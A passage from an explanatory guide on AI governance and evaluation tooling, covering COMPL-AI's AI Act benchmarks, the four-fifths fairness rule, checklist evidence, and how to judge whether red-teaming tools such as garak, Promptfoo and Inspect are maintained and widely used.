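A register brings the systems, their risks and the measures against those risks into one place. VerifyWise is a web application for this, and it can link entries to frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. A spreadsheet would do for one chatbot. Part of the broadband company's register might look like this:

| Risk | Control | Person responsible | Evidence |
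|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above £50 | Limit in the code | Head of payments | Saved attacks, rerun on the current release |
| False promise after a failed refund | Filter that also receives the refund service's error | Chatbot team leader | Weekly search of traces |
| Customer wrongly denied a refund | Appeal to a member of staff | | |

The blank cells in the last row are probably the most useful part, because a manager can see from them that the company has promised customers an appeal that nobody runs. But the first row can look just as good whether the attacks were run yesterday or two years ago, so each piece of evidence needs a date and the version of the chatbot it covers.

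### Toolkits that link tests to principles or law

AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, combines questions about how an organisation manages its AI with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. It was made mainly for models that classify or predict, such as a system that scores job applicants. Project Moonshot, from the same initiative, is for language models and combines benchmarks with red-teaming.

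COMPL-AI also tests language models, but its tests are based on the AI Act. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) turned the Act's duties into technical requirements where they could, grouped the requirements under the Act's six ethical principles, and chose benchmarks for each. They then tested 12 models.

Article 50(1) is one of the easier duties to follow from the law to a number.

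| Step | What it contains | The judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | Whether to test the model or the whole product |
| Technical criterion | The model must deny being human | Whether answering a question honestly is enough to inform someone |
| Benchmark | 74 invented scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading | Which questions real customers would ask |
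| Score | The share of scenarios in which the model denies being human | What share would be good enough |

The second step changes the most. A chatbot could answer all 74 questions correctly and still break the law, because many customers would never think to ask whether they were talking to a machine. A clear notice above the chat window telling everyone so would probably be enough to comply, even if the chatbot failed several of the questions. The article also makes an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, which the benchmark does not.

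Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation because they couldn't assume access to the products built on them. The broadband company's instructions might tell the model to call itself Emma from customer service, which could easily change its answers. The company should ask the finished chatbot the questions and check separately that the notice appears on every device.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.97 on this test, or 72 of the 74 scenarios, while Yi-34B scored 0.36. Yi-34B's score is clearly bad, but the Act sets no pass mark, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo's is acceptable. Guldimann and colleagues say that they can't draw conclusions about compliance from their scores until official standards exist, and that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted in a press release on Business Wire, was similarly careful, welcoming the project as "a first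 step" in translating the Act into technical requirements.

### What disappears in the average

COMPL-AI then averages the scores for each principle. Guldimann and colleagues give every requirement equal weight because the Act doesn't rank them. Their published figures for two models show what this does to the principle of transparency:

| Requirement under transparency | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-13B |
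|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, performance and limitations | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Interpretability | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Disclosure of AI presence | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traceability (watermarks in the text) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Llama 2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same score for transparency, although Llama 2-13B denied being human in every scenario and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 59%. GPT-3.5 Turbo made up the difference mainly with better results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. These tests are somewhat relevant to transparency because the Act requires providers to report what a model can do, but the provider of a weak model could meet that requirement by reporting its weaknesses honestly.

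Some of the other scores reflect the limits of the tests more than the behaviour of the models. All 12 models got a perfect score for protecting users' privacy because the benchmark couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them. Human oversight has no score because Guldimann and colleagues found nothing in that principle that they could require of a model by itself. Readers can't tell from the averages alone whether a model meets a duty or whether nobody can measure it yet.

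*COMPL-AI*, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, has changed since the 2024 study. According to its GitHub page, the suite now runs on Inspect, and scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even for benchmarks with the same name. In March 2026 the developers were still updating how the tests map to the law. Their list included a test for whether a model claims to be human but none for privacy, copyright or watermarks. They had no numbered releases, so a report that uses COMPL-AI should give the commit.

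### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Compliance tools and templates written before then may still show the old deadlines, even if their tests are correct.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for models released from then on, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
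| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, under Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys | 2 August 2028 |

The dates in the first row come from ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of general-purpose models may use the voluntary Code, or another method, to show that they meet those duties.

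For example, the broadband company would come under Article 50(1) if it offered its chatbot to customers in Ireland. An ordinary support chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk, but software that shortlists job applicants generally is. The company therefore has to classify its systems by use before it runs any tests, and a register is a sensible place to record the classifications.

### A US hiring rule inside fairness software

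Suppose the company does use software to shortlist applicants for its call centre, and the software picks 30% of the women and 45% of the men. A fairness tool might divide the lower selection rate by the higher one:

0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

Many such tools report a failure below 0.8, a threshold taken from US employment guidelines of 1978. Under those guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) points out that the guidelines also allow exceptions, so a smaller gap can count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule a check used at the start of an investigation and warned employers against relying on it alone.

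Software can easily calculate the ratio without applying these qualifications, one of which concerns the number of applicants. If the company selected 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men, the gap is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. A larger employer might select 40% of 5,000 women and 48% of 5,000 men. Its ratio of 0.83 would pass, even though the gap is about eight standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

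The ratio is even less informative under another country's law. Under Britain's Equality Act, a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no four-fifths threshold. A British employer with a ratio of 0.67 might have a good defence if its test measured a skill that the job really needed and no fairer test would do, while an employer with 0.83 might have none. Both employers need to know why the rates differ, which the fairness tool can't show. In the US, an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects.

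The rule makes even less sense outside hiring. If the chatbot approves refunds for 96% of one group of customers and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.94 and the tool reports a pass. If somebody enters refusals instead, the rates are 4% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.4. A programmer can therefore decide the result, perhaps without realising it, by choosing which outcome to count.

### A review of 18 governance tools

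Kaye and Dixon's discussion of the four-fifths rule is part of a review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They looked at more than 30 tools and related documents, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. They also read research published between 2017 and 2023 on ways of measuring fairness and explaining models, and used it to pick out three measures they considered unsuitable for many current uses.

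The three were fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, SHAP, and LIME. Kaye and Dixon argue that SHAP and LIME, both input attribution methods, can mislead when people use them to explain complex models. LIME samples at random, so it can give different explanations of the same decision when run twice. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant.

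Seven of the 18 tools, or 39%, mentioned, recommended or included at least one of the three measures. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* made this sound like a count of defective tools, but a mention was enough for a tool to be counted. One of the seven, from Singapore's financial regulator, comes with a document that mentions SHAP and LIME and includes a warning that they may themselves introduce bias. Another was counted because the US Government Accountability Office named AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM developed, as an example of guidance. Kaye and Dixon object to one of the several methods in that toolkit. The whole OECD catalogue counts as a single tool, although 15 of its entries feature the disputed measures. With only 18 tools in the sample, reclassifying one would change the share by almost six percentage points.

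The case for including AI Verify on the list is stronger, because its software has a plug-in that uses SHAP. Using SHAP is still not necessarily a mistake, because it suits the classifiers that AI Verify was mainly made to test.

A more worrying finding is how hard the four-fifths rule was to see. Only one of the 18 tools appeared to name it directly. Others brought it in by recommending fairness software that had the 80% threshold in its code or in the research behind it. A public body in another country could therefore apply a US hiring rule without knowing it. Before using a fairness score, a buyer should find out where its threshold came from. (Whether the fairness toolkits themselves are still maintained is a separate problem.)

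Pam Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD had indicated it was willing to work on improvements, and she hoped for meaningful progress within six months. This was the critic's account, not a commitment from the OECD. In a later study, *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, Kaye (2025) compared tools in use in Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concluded that publishers should assess their tools before release, but that some faults may appear only when people use the tools.

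Chile's rules for buying AI contain a good idea for avoiding such faults. They require an assessment of the fairness measures themselves, and make the public body that is buying the system responsible for choosing them, not the seller. (Chile is also one of the seven, because its standard terms mention LIME.)

### Do checklists change what people do?

Even a checklist of simple questions can help, because people forget things, especially near a deadline, and a blank answer is easier to notice than a conversation that never took place. Naming a person beside each question also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has dealt with it.

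The objection to checklists is that busy teams soon learn to tick every box a release requires, whether or not they have done the work. Public bodies face this problem when they buy AI, because they want safeguards but often turn to AI to save scarce money. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a real risk that procedures meant to protect marginalised groups will become performative as a result. Kaye and Dixon argue more generally that governance tools can create false confidence. A useless checklist can therefore be worse than none if a manager relies on it and skips a test.

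Direct evidence on AI checklists is thin, and the best-known checklist studies come from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) covered eight hospitals that introduced a checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered 101 hospitals, where deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

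Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, so other changes may have affected the results. Researchers also helped the first group of hospitals introduce theirs. A checklist plausibly works when it comes with training and changes how a team behaves, and does much less when it is just an instruction from above. Surgeons usually find out within weeks whether the patient recovered, an advantage that AI teams lack.

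The evidence from software is mixed. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. But a code of general principles is a weaker prompt than a specific question about a specific product. Boyd (2021) got a more hopeful result in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, a small study in which engineers examined an unfamiliar dataset. The study can't show whether noticing a problem would have led the engineers to delay a product.

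There is better evidence on how people fill in the forms. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. People filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. Safety reviewers most need the limitations and evaluation sections, so a card's existence is a poor sign that it contains anything useful. The forms do at least make these gaps visible, as their supporters would expect.

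The broadband company should probably keep its release checklist to a dozen questions and, wherever it can, ask for a link to a transcript, test log or register entry instead of a tick. The person who signs it must be able to delay the release. To test the checklist, a manager could submit a form once or twice a year with a red-teaming report for the wrong version of the chatbot and see whether anyone refuses to sign.

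## Checking whether a project is still maintained

The broadband company wants to rerun its saved attacks before every release, perhaps for years. Its red-teaming tool will need repairs in that time because model providers will change their APIs and the libraries the tool depends on will change. The project's web page may look the same even if the people who made those repairs have left, so users have to check the record of work on the project.

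### The date of the last commit

The quickest check is the date of the last commit to the main branch, which holds a project's current version. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) used this date to classify 28 tools that test whether a model withstands altered or hostile inputs. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, searched GitHub with 43 terms and inspected 334 candidates by hand, keeping only reusable software with an open-source licence. The 28 tools first appeared between 2016 and 2025.

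They counted a tool as active if somebody had committed to its main branch in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools passed and 22 did not, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it, which makes a repository read-only. The inactive tools included CleverHans, which had more stars than any other tool in the study, over 6,400. Its last commit was in 2023, yet it gained another 221 stars in 2025. (Stars are weak evidence of use as well.)

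Eleven of the 28 tools had a commit in 2025, so a one-year limit instead of the 180-day limit could have doubled the number of tools counted as active.

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long projects last. A plain average of lifespans would be too low, because some projects are still going. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, which gives the share of projects still active at age t as

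S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each age up to t at which projects stopped contributes one factor. In that factor, d is the number of projects that stopped at that age, and n is the number still under observation just before it.

Suppose that of four projects, one stops after a year, one is still active at two years old, one stops after three years and one is still active at four. When the first project stops, the estimated share still active falls to 3/4, or 75%. The two-year-old project leaves the calculation after year two, since nobody knows how long it will last. One of the remaining two stops at three years, so the estimate falls to 75% × 1/2 = 37.5%.

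For 27 robustness tools (excluding the archived one), the median time to inactivity was 40.63 months. An estimated 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five. The paper also reports a second set of results, with a median of 34.7 months, 86% active after one year and 26% after five. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days. The study counts a project as inactive from 180 days after its last commit, so the second set probably counts from the last commit itself. If so, about half of the projects received their last commit before they were three years old. The estimates beyond five years depend on very few projects.

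An earlier study of tools that look for unfair treatment of groups, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), found that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years, the same share as in the second set of robustness figures.

The fairness paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives its sample size as 50 projects in one place, 61 in several others and 62 in another. It classifies 32.2% of the projects as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, which fits none of those totals but would fit 19, 37 and 3 projects out of 59. Its statistical test compares 20 active projects with 36 inactive ones. These discrepancies would not change the conclusion that most of the projects were no longer active. However, the percentages are not directly comparable with those for robustness tools, because Mim and colleagues assigned each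 status with a classifier trained on 1,003 other repositories, using features such as the number of contributors and the longest gap between commits.

Inactive software may still work well, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress. Deon's ethics checklist needs few changes, and changing a benchmark every month would make old scores useless for comparison. A collection of jailbreaks goes out of date much faster, so a year without updates should worry a user of garak much more than a user of Deon.

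### Signs beyond the last commit

It also matters who made the recent commits. Many projects use bots to update the version numbers of the libraries they depend on, and a project that accepts these updates automatically can pass the 180-day rule long after the last person has left. Reading the last 20 commits takes a few minutes and shows whether anyone has fixed a bug or added a test. Automated work isn't always a sign of neglect, though. Larson, who maintains TransformerLens, is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the code needed to support a new type of model, and people can still review that code.

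A busy project can also look idle on its main branch. TransformerLens contributors send their changes to a branch called "dev", and much of the work on version 3.0 took place on another branch before reaching the main one. GitHub lists every branch of a repository with the date of its latest change.

Average response times can be misleading. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the busiest of the five active robustness tools, took an average of 173 days to close an issue (a bug report or request), while the inactive CleverHans had averaged 80 days. ASTRA-RL, also active, averaged about an hour but had closed only one issue. A few very slow cases also distort the averages. Across the 28 tools, closed issues and proposed changes that mentioned "API" had stayed open for a mean of 54 days but a median of 5.

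These averages also leave out open issues, so a project that ignores every difficult report can appear to resolve issues quickly. A better check is to take the ten newest issues that are at least a month old and count how many have a reply from a maintainer. A low count may be misleading if the maintainers answer questions on Discord or a mailing list instead.

The number of contributors is easy to find, but it is a poor measure of how many people could keep the project going, because many contributors to a large project send one small fix and never return. garak has 99 contributors, according to Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, and Inspect has more than 240, according to UK AISI. The record for version 0.4.12 of lm-evaluation-harness lists 30 authors (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*), but only two people signed EleutherAI's release notes for version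 0.4.8 as the harness's team.

TransformerLens has depended even more heavily on individuals. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he became its primary maintainer, part time, after another researcher asked whether he was interested. Larson, who had worked with him elsewhere, took over in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back. The library survived both handovers and then had its biggest release, but it was lucky that someone suitable was available each time. Users can check who published a project's last five releases. If the same person published them all, the project might stop when that person changes jobs.

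Support for current models matters most for interpretability tools, because they must work with each model's internal structure. Larson says that before version 3.0, TransformerLens lagged behind the field while requests for particular models accumulated. Tools that only exchange text with a model may work with a new one immediately, even if nobody has updated the attacks they include. In either case, it is best to install the tool in a clean environment and run it on the intended model with a few cases whose results are known.

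The archived flag is reliable when it appears, but owners seldom use it. Of the 23 robustness tools that had become inactive, only PromptBench had the flag. It tests language models and had gained 1,386 stars in 2023.

This information has to come from the repository itself, because directories can be badly out of date. One Ecosyste.ms page dates the last change to garak to 9 May 2025, but garak had a new commit on 6 November 2026. Another Ecosyste.ms page lists no releases for Inspect, while piwheels' *inspect-ai* lists 20 versions from 7 February to 2 April 2025 alone. Many Python projects publish their versions on a package index without creating a matching release on GitHub, so a user should check both places.

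### Twenty projects checked

Agent Security Index recorded the latest releases and commits of ten open-source red-teaming and evaluation tools on 9 November 2026. To pass the 180-day rule on that date, a tool needed a commit on or after 13 May.

| Tool | Owner | Latest release | Last commit | Days since last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
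| Giskard | Giskard | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| Inspect | UK AISI, with Meridian Labs | 7 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| garak | NVIDIA | 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 4 |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI | 12 November 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 17 |
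| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | 27 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 | 160 |
| FuzzyAI | CyberArk | None | 6 February 2026 | 276 |
| promptmap | An individual developer | None | 1 December 2025 | 343 |

Eight tools pass, but FuzzyAI and promptmap do not. AgentDojo will fail by the end of November unless it gets another commit, although failing matters less for a benchmark than for a scanner.

Applying the same limit to releases would leave only six. DeepTeam's developers were still changing its code in October, but its latest release on GitHub was almost a year old. Someone who installs that release may miss almost a year of fixes. Installing the newest code from the repository would include them, along with any changes the developers haven't finished testing.

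Eight out of ten is a much higher active share than the five out of 28 in the robustness study, mainly because people compile the two kinds of list differently. Someone writing a guide to the best tools of 2026 starts with tools that people currently talk about, and has little reason to include one abandoned in 2021. Owotogbe and colleagues searched for every tool that met their criteria, including forgotten ones. But they kept at most the ten most-starred repositories for each search term, which favoured popular projects, so the active share among all robustness tools may be even lower.

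The recommended tools are also younger. garak's repository dates from May 2023, and Inspect was first released publicly in May 2024. Even in the less favourable of the two sets of survival estimates, 62% of robustness tools were still active after two years, but only 30% were after four. A high pass rate among young tools is therefore only weak evidence that they will still have maintainers in 2029.

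The next table adds ten projects, including some from the other kinds of tool. Its dates come from release announcements, project pages and the two repository studies. A release shows somebody was working on the project then, but there may have been later commits.

| Project | Kind | Owner | Latest evidence of its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Evaluation | EleutherAI | Version 0.4.12 on 11 May 2026 |
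| Petri | Evaluation | Meridian Labs | Version 3.0 in May 2026, then small updates |
| ART | Red-teaming | LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body | Active on 21 January 2026 |
| TextAttack | Red-teaming | University researchers | Last commit in 2025; inactive on 21 January 2026 |
| CleverHans | Red-teaming | University researchers | Last commit in 2023 |
| PromptBench | Red-teaming | Microsoft | Last commit in 2024; archived |
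| TransformerLens | Interpretability | Independent; Larson is primary maintainer | Version 3.0 on 17 April 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Monitoring | OpenTelemetry | New repository in June 2026; no release by 21 August |
| COMPL-AI | Governance | ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI | Still changing in March 2026; no numbered releases |
| Deon | Governance | DrivenData | Active in the 2025 fairness study |

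The latest release of lm-evaluation-harness in the table came out 182 days before 9 November, so it would miss a 180-day limit on releases by two days. That margin is too small to justify dropping a widely known harness, but it is a reason to check its repository for recent commits.

### Who pays, and what a new owner can change

Governments, companies, investors, universities and volunteers all support these tools, and any of them can stop. The UK government backs Inspect, and its users also help. METR, for example, has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. A university tool often depends on one research project, and Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that such tools tend to become inactive once the paper is published or the grant ends.

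Company backing doesn't guarantee that a project will be maintained either. Their table lists seven robustness tools from companies, of which five had become inactive, compared with 17 of the 20 from universities. With so few tools, the difference could be due to chance. ART, one of the two company tools still active, has had some extra protection since 2020, when IBM contributed it to the Linux Foundation's AI body. A foundation can keep a project's name and accounts under neutral control if a sponsor leaves, but it can't make anyone continue developing the code.

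Changes of ownership have become common. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) found acquisition records for 23 of the 83 tools in its directory, which includes commercial products. For 14 of the 23, the first recorded acquisition was in 2026.

The sale that matters most to the broadband company is Promptfoo's. The firm had a team of 23 and had raised $23.6 million from investors, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the firm. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source project while building Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses.

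Promptfoo may become less neutral now that OpenAI owns it, since companies use it to compare models from OpenAI and its competitors. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo say the tool will remain open source and will continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". They were joining OpenAI themselves, so they had an interest in reassuring customers. Eight months later the code was still under the MIT licence and still changing daily, which supports at least their promise to keep it open source.

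Outsiders can read the code and would notice an instruction to treat OpenAI's models leniently. Omissions are harder to detect. If a new kind of attack worked especially well on OpenAI's models, the tool's developers could add it late or leave it out, and the code wouldn't show why. Useful features could also appear in Frontier first. There is no evidence that either has happened. A buyer comparing OpenAI's models with others could guard against bias by running a second tool, such as garak, and using a judge model from a company whose models aren't being compared.

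The licence covers only the code. Agent Security Index says the free edition of Promptfoo is limited to 10,000 probes a month, presumably because Promptfoo's own servers generate many of the attacks. If every attempt counts as a probe, a scan of 10,000 attempts would use the broadband company's whole monthly allowance. A new owner can change such a limit without changing the licence, so the broadband company should check which features still work when it uses its own model to write the attacks.

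Petri moved in the opposite direction, from an AI developer to a non-profit. Anthropic says it gave the tool to Meridian Labs so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. It compares the move with its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. The transfer addresses the worry about ownership fairly well, but it makes several tools depend on one organisation. Meridian Labs' founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect, which Petri runs on, and the organisation also works on Scout and Bloom. If it ran short of money, development of all these tools could slow at once, though UK AISI's continuing role should reduce that risk for Inspect.

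Most of these tools use Hugging Face. TransformerLens loads its models from the company's site, and harnesses download many of their datasets from it. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia also publishes its own models and owns garak, so it has some of the same conflicts of interest as OpenAI. A team can protect itself from changes to the site by keeping its own copies of the exact model and test files it uses, if their licences allow it.

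In a similar sale in January 2026, ClickHouse bought Langfuse, a monitoring tool that already stored its traces in ClickHouse's database, and said Langfuse would remain open source. ClickHouse has little reason to make Langfuse work well with competing databases, which matters mostly to teams that run their own copy of Langfuse.

### Forks, pinned versions and compromised packages

If an owner abandons a tool or takes it in an unwelcome direction, anyone can fork it and continue from the last open version. Changing the licence on future releases doesn't cancel the permission already given for earlier ones. But a fork needs maintainers, and few have any. CleverHans has 1,400 forks on GitHub, more than any other tool in the robustness study. Most people fork a repository only to try a change or send a fix, so a high fork count doesn't mean the project has a successor.

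Pinning a tool, a more ordinary precaution, means telling its installer to fetch one exact version every time. A lock file does the same for all the libraries that the tool uses. Inspect, for example, released 20 versions in early 2025, about one every three days, and its version numbers suggest that the rate has hardly changed since. Without a pin, two Inspect tests run a week apart would probably use different versions.

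Major releases can also remove features. Meyer removed a recently added sparse autoencoder feature from TransformerLens 2.0 shortly before release and directed its users to SAELens. Larson plans to remove the library's old way of loading models in the next major version, so code from many published experiments will then run only with an older release.

Owotogbe and colleagues advise organisations that rely on a test result to record the tool's exact version and settings and the versions of the libraries involved. They also advise recording whether the project was active, the date, and the rule used to decide this.

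Pins also offer some protection against attacks on the tools themselves. In March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that garak and other tools can use to reach models from many providers. Installing either version could expose a user's passwords and cloud keys. A team that installed the newest version that day could have received the malicious code, but teams whose lock files named an earlier version did not. A lock file can also store a fingerprint of each package file, so the installer rejects a file that someone has altered since.

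But pinning a tool also keeps out security fixes. The broadband company could use one version for all the tests of a given release, then update every month or two, waiting a few days first in case someone reports a problem with the new version. It should run the tool in a sandbox with a model key that has a low spending limit and no access to the live customer database, so that an attacker who compromised the package could steal little.

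The company also needs to be able to switch from Promptfoo to another tool. Its saved attacks, labelled replies and judge's instructions took far more work to create than Promptfoo took to install. If it keeps them in plain text files outside Promptfoo, a programmer could probably move them to PyRIT or Inspect in a few days.

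## Finding out how much a tool is used

The broadband company would rather depend on a tool that many others use, because somebody will probably have run into its worst bugs already. It may also need to judge a supplier's claim that its own testing tool is "the industry standard". But anyone can install open-source software anonymously, and companies that test their products privately seldom say which tools they used. The company therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, some of which reflects real use much more closely than the rest.

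| Evidence | What it shows at best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stars on GitHub | Somebody noticed the project | People can buy them |
| Downloads | A computer fetched the package | Automated systems fetch the same package again and again |
| Dependent packages | Another public project builds on the tool | Misses private code and programs that people run directly |
| Citations | A researcher knew of the tool | Includes papers that only criticise it, and misses most companies |
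| The owner's user count | How many people have used it | Often has no published method |
| Named adopters | A particular organisation uses it | The tool's maker usually picks the examples |
| System cards and official evaluations | What somebody did with the tool | Few organisations publish them |

Evidence lower in the table measures real use more directly, although a user count reported by a tool's owner can be harder to check than a download figure.

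### Stars and the people who sell them

On 9 November 2026, Promptfoo had 26,998 stars, garak 9,967, PyRIT 4,777 and Inspect 3,209, according to Agent Security Index. Starring a tool takes one click and doesn't require installing it. The Linux Foundation warns on LFX Insights, its dashboard for open-source projects, that star and fork counts can be artificially inflated.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched public GitHub records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository, did at most one other thing there that day, and did nothing else on GitHub. The other was a group of accounts that kept starring the same repositories at about the same time, as they would if a seller were filling orders. They looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, where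 each repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

The two patterns picked out 6.0 million stars, about 2% of the 326 million in the records. A repository with some of these stars hadn't necessarily bought them, because sellers' accounts also star popular projects to look ordinary. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars and these were over half of its new stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than a tenth of its total stars. This left 18,617 repositories. At the peak, in July 2024, they made up 17% of repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month.

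Nobody can tell by looking at a star whether it is fake, so the researchers checked their method indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of the missing campaign repositories had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably meant to spread malware.

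That check is less reassuring about the repositories that survived, because any false accusations are likely to be concentrated among them. He and colleagues examined about 580 of these, and 96 were AI projects, the largest group after spam and phishing. Many accompanied academic papers or belonged to start-ups, which have a motive to buy stars because some investors treat them as a sign of demand. The researchers avoid naming projects that look legitimate, so the study is no reason to suspect any particular safety tool.

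Buying stars doesn't seem to help a project much. A 1% rise in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase that followed a 1% rise in real stars, and by slightly fewer real stars in the long run. These are only correlations, and projects that buy stars may have other problems that explain them.

Stars are cheap to buy, though. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 report that found them on sale for €0.08 each. Those disappeared within a month, but stars from longer-lasting accounts cost €0.80. At that price, a project with Inspect's star count could match Promptfoo's for about €19,000.

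Swierzy and colleagues broke four popularity and maintenance scores into their components and judged how much effort a maintainer would need to fake each one. Among the components that are measured automatically, they considered stars and other counts limited to one per account the hardest to fake. Commit dates are much easier to fake because a maintainer can write any history and upload it to GitHub, so the 180-day rule for active projects relies on honest maintainers. The ratings are judgements based on existing software and known incidents, and the researchers didn't test most of them by faking anything.

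### What a download count includes

Stars and downloads can rank tools differently even when nobody cheats. In 2024 Ecosyste.ms listed OpenAI Evals with 14,102 stars and 3,286 downloads in a month, while Cloudsmith's *lm-eval* listed lm-evaluation-harness with 5,770 stars and 53,323 downloads in a week. At those rates, lm-evaluation-harness had about 70 times the downloads with fewer than half the stars. OpenAI's name probably attracted many of the stars, and the download count leaves out anyone who copied the OpenAI Evals repository instead of installing the package.

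PyPI, the main index of Python packages, doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them highly inaccurate. Installers that keep a local copy of a package lower the count, scripts can inflate it, and mirrors (copies of the index on other servers) can raise or lower it. When PyPI removed its counters in 2013, a single mirroring script accounted for about a quarter of downloads, according to Distutils-SIG's *PyPI Download Counts*. But the raw logs are public, and several websites calculate totals from them, each using its own rules.

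Even a package's developers may not understand its download numbers. In *PyPI in the face*, Estève examines downloads of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library he helps develop. In 2025 it had about 100 million downloads a month, but its website had only 1.2 million visitors. On one day in May, more than half of the downloads came from computers running Amazon's version of Linux, which suggests automated jobs in Amazon's cloud. Many automated tests are labelled as such in the logs, but these accounted for only 10–15% of the downloads, so excluding them would do little to correct the count.

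Installing scikit-learn normally also installs joblib, a library it needs, yet in May 2025 scikit-learn had 102 million downloads and joblib only 87 million. Estève offers several guesses but no firm explanation. He thinks a package's long-term download trend is acceptable as a very rough guide, but that comparing two packages' downloads is misleading.

A new package can have so few real users that mirroring programs download it more often than people do. In March 2025 skore, a new companion package to scikit-learn, had about 2,200 downloads. Of these, 771 came from a program that copies packages to mirrors and 642 from pip and uv, the two installers that most people use. A new safety tool with 2,000 downloads may therefore have far fewer users than that number suggests.

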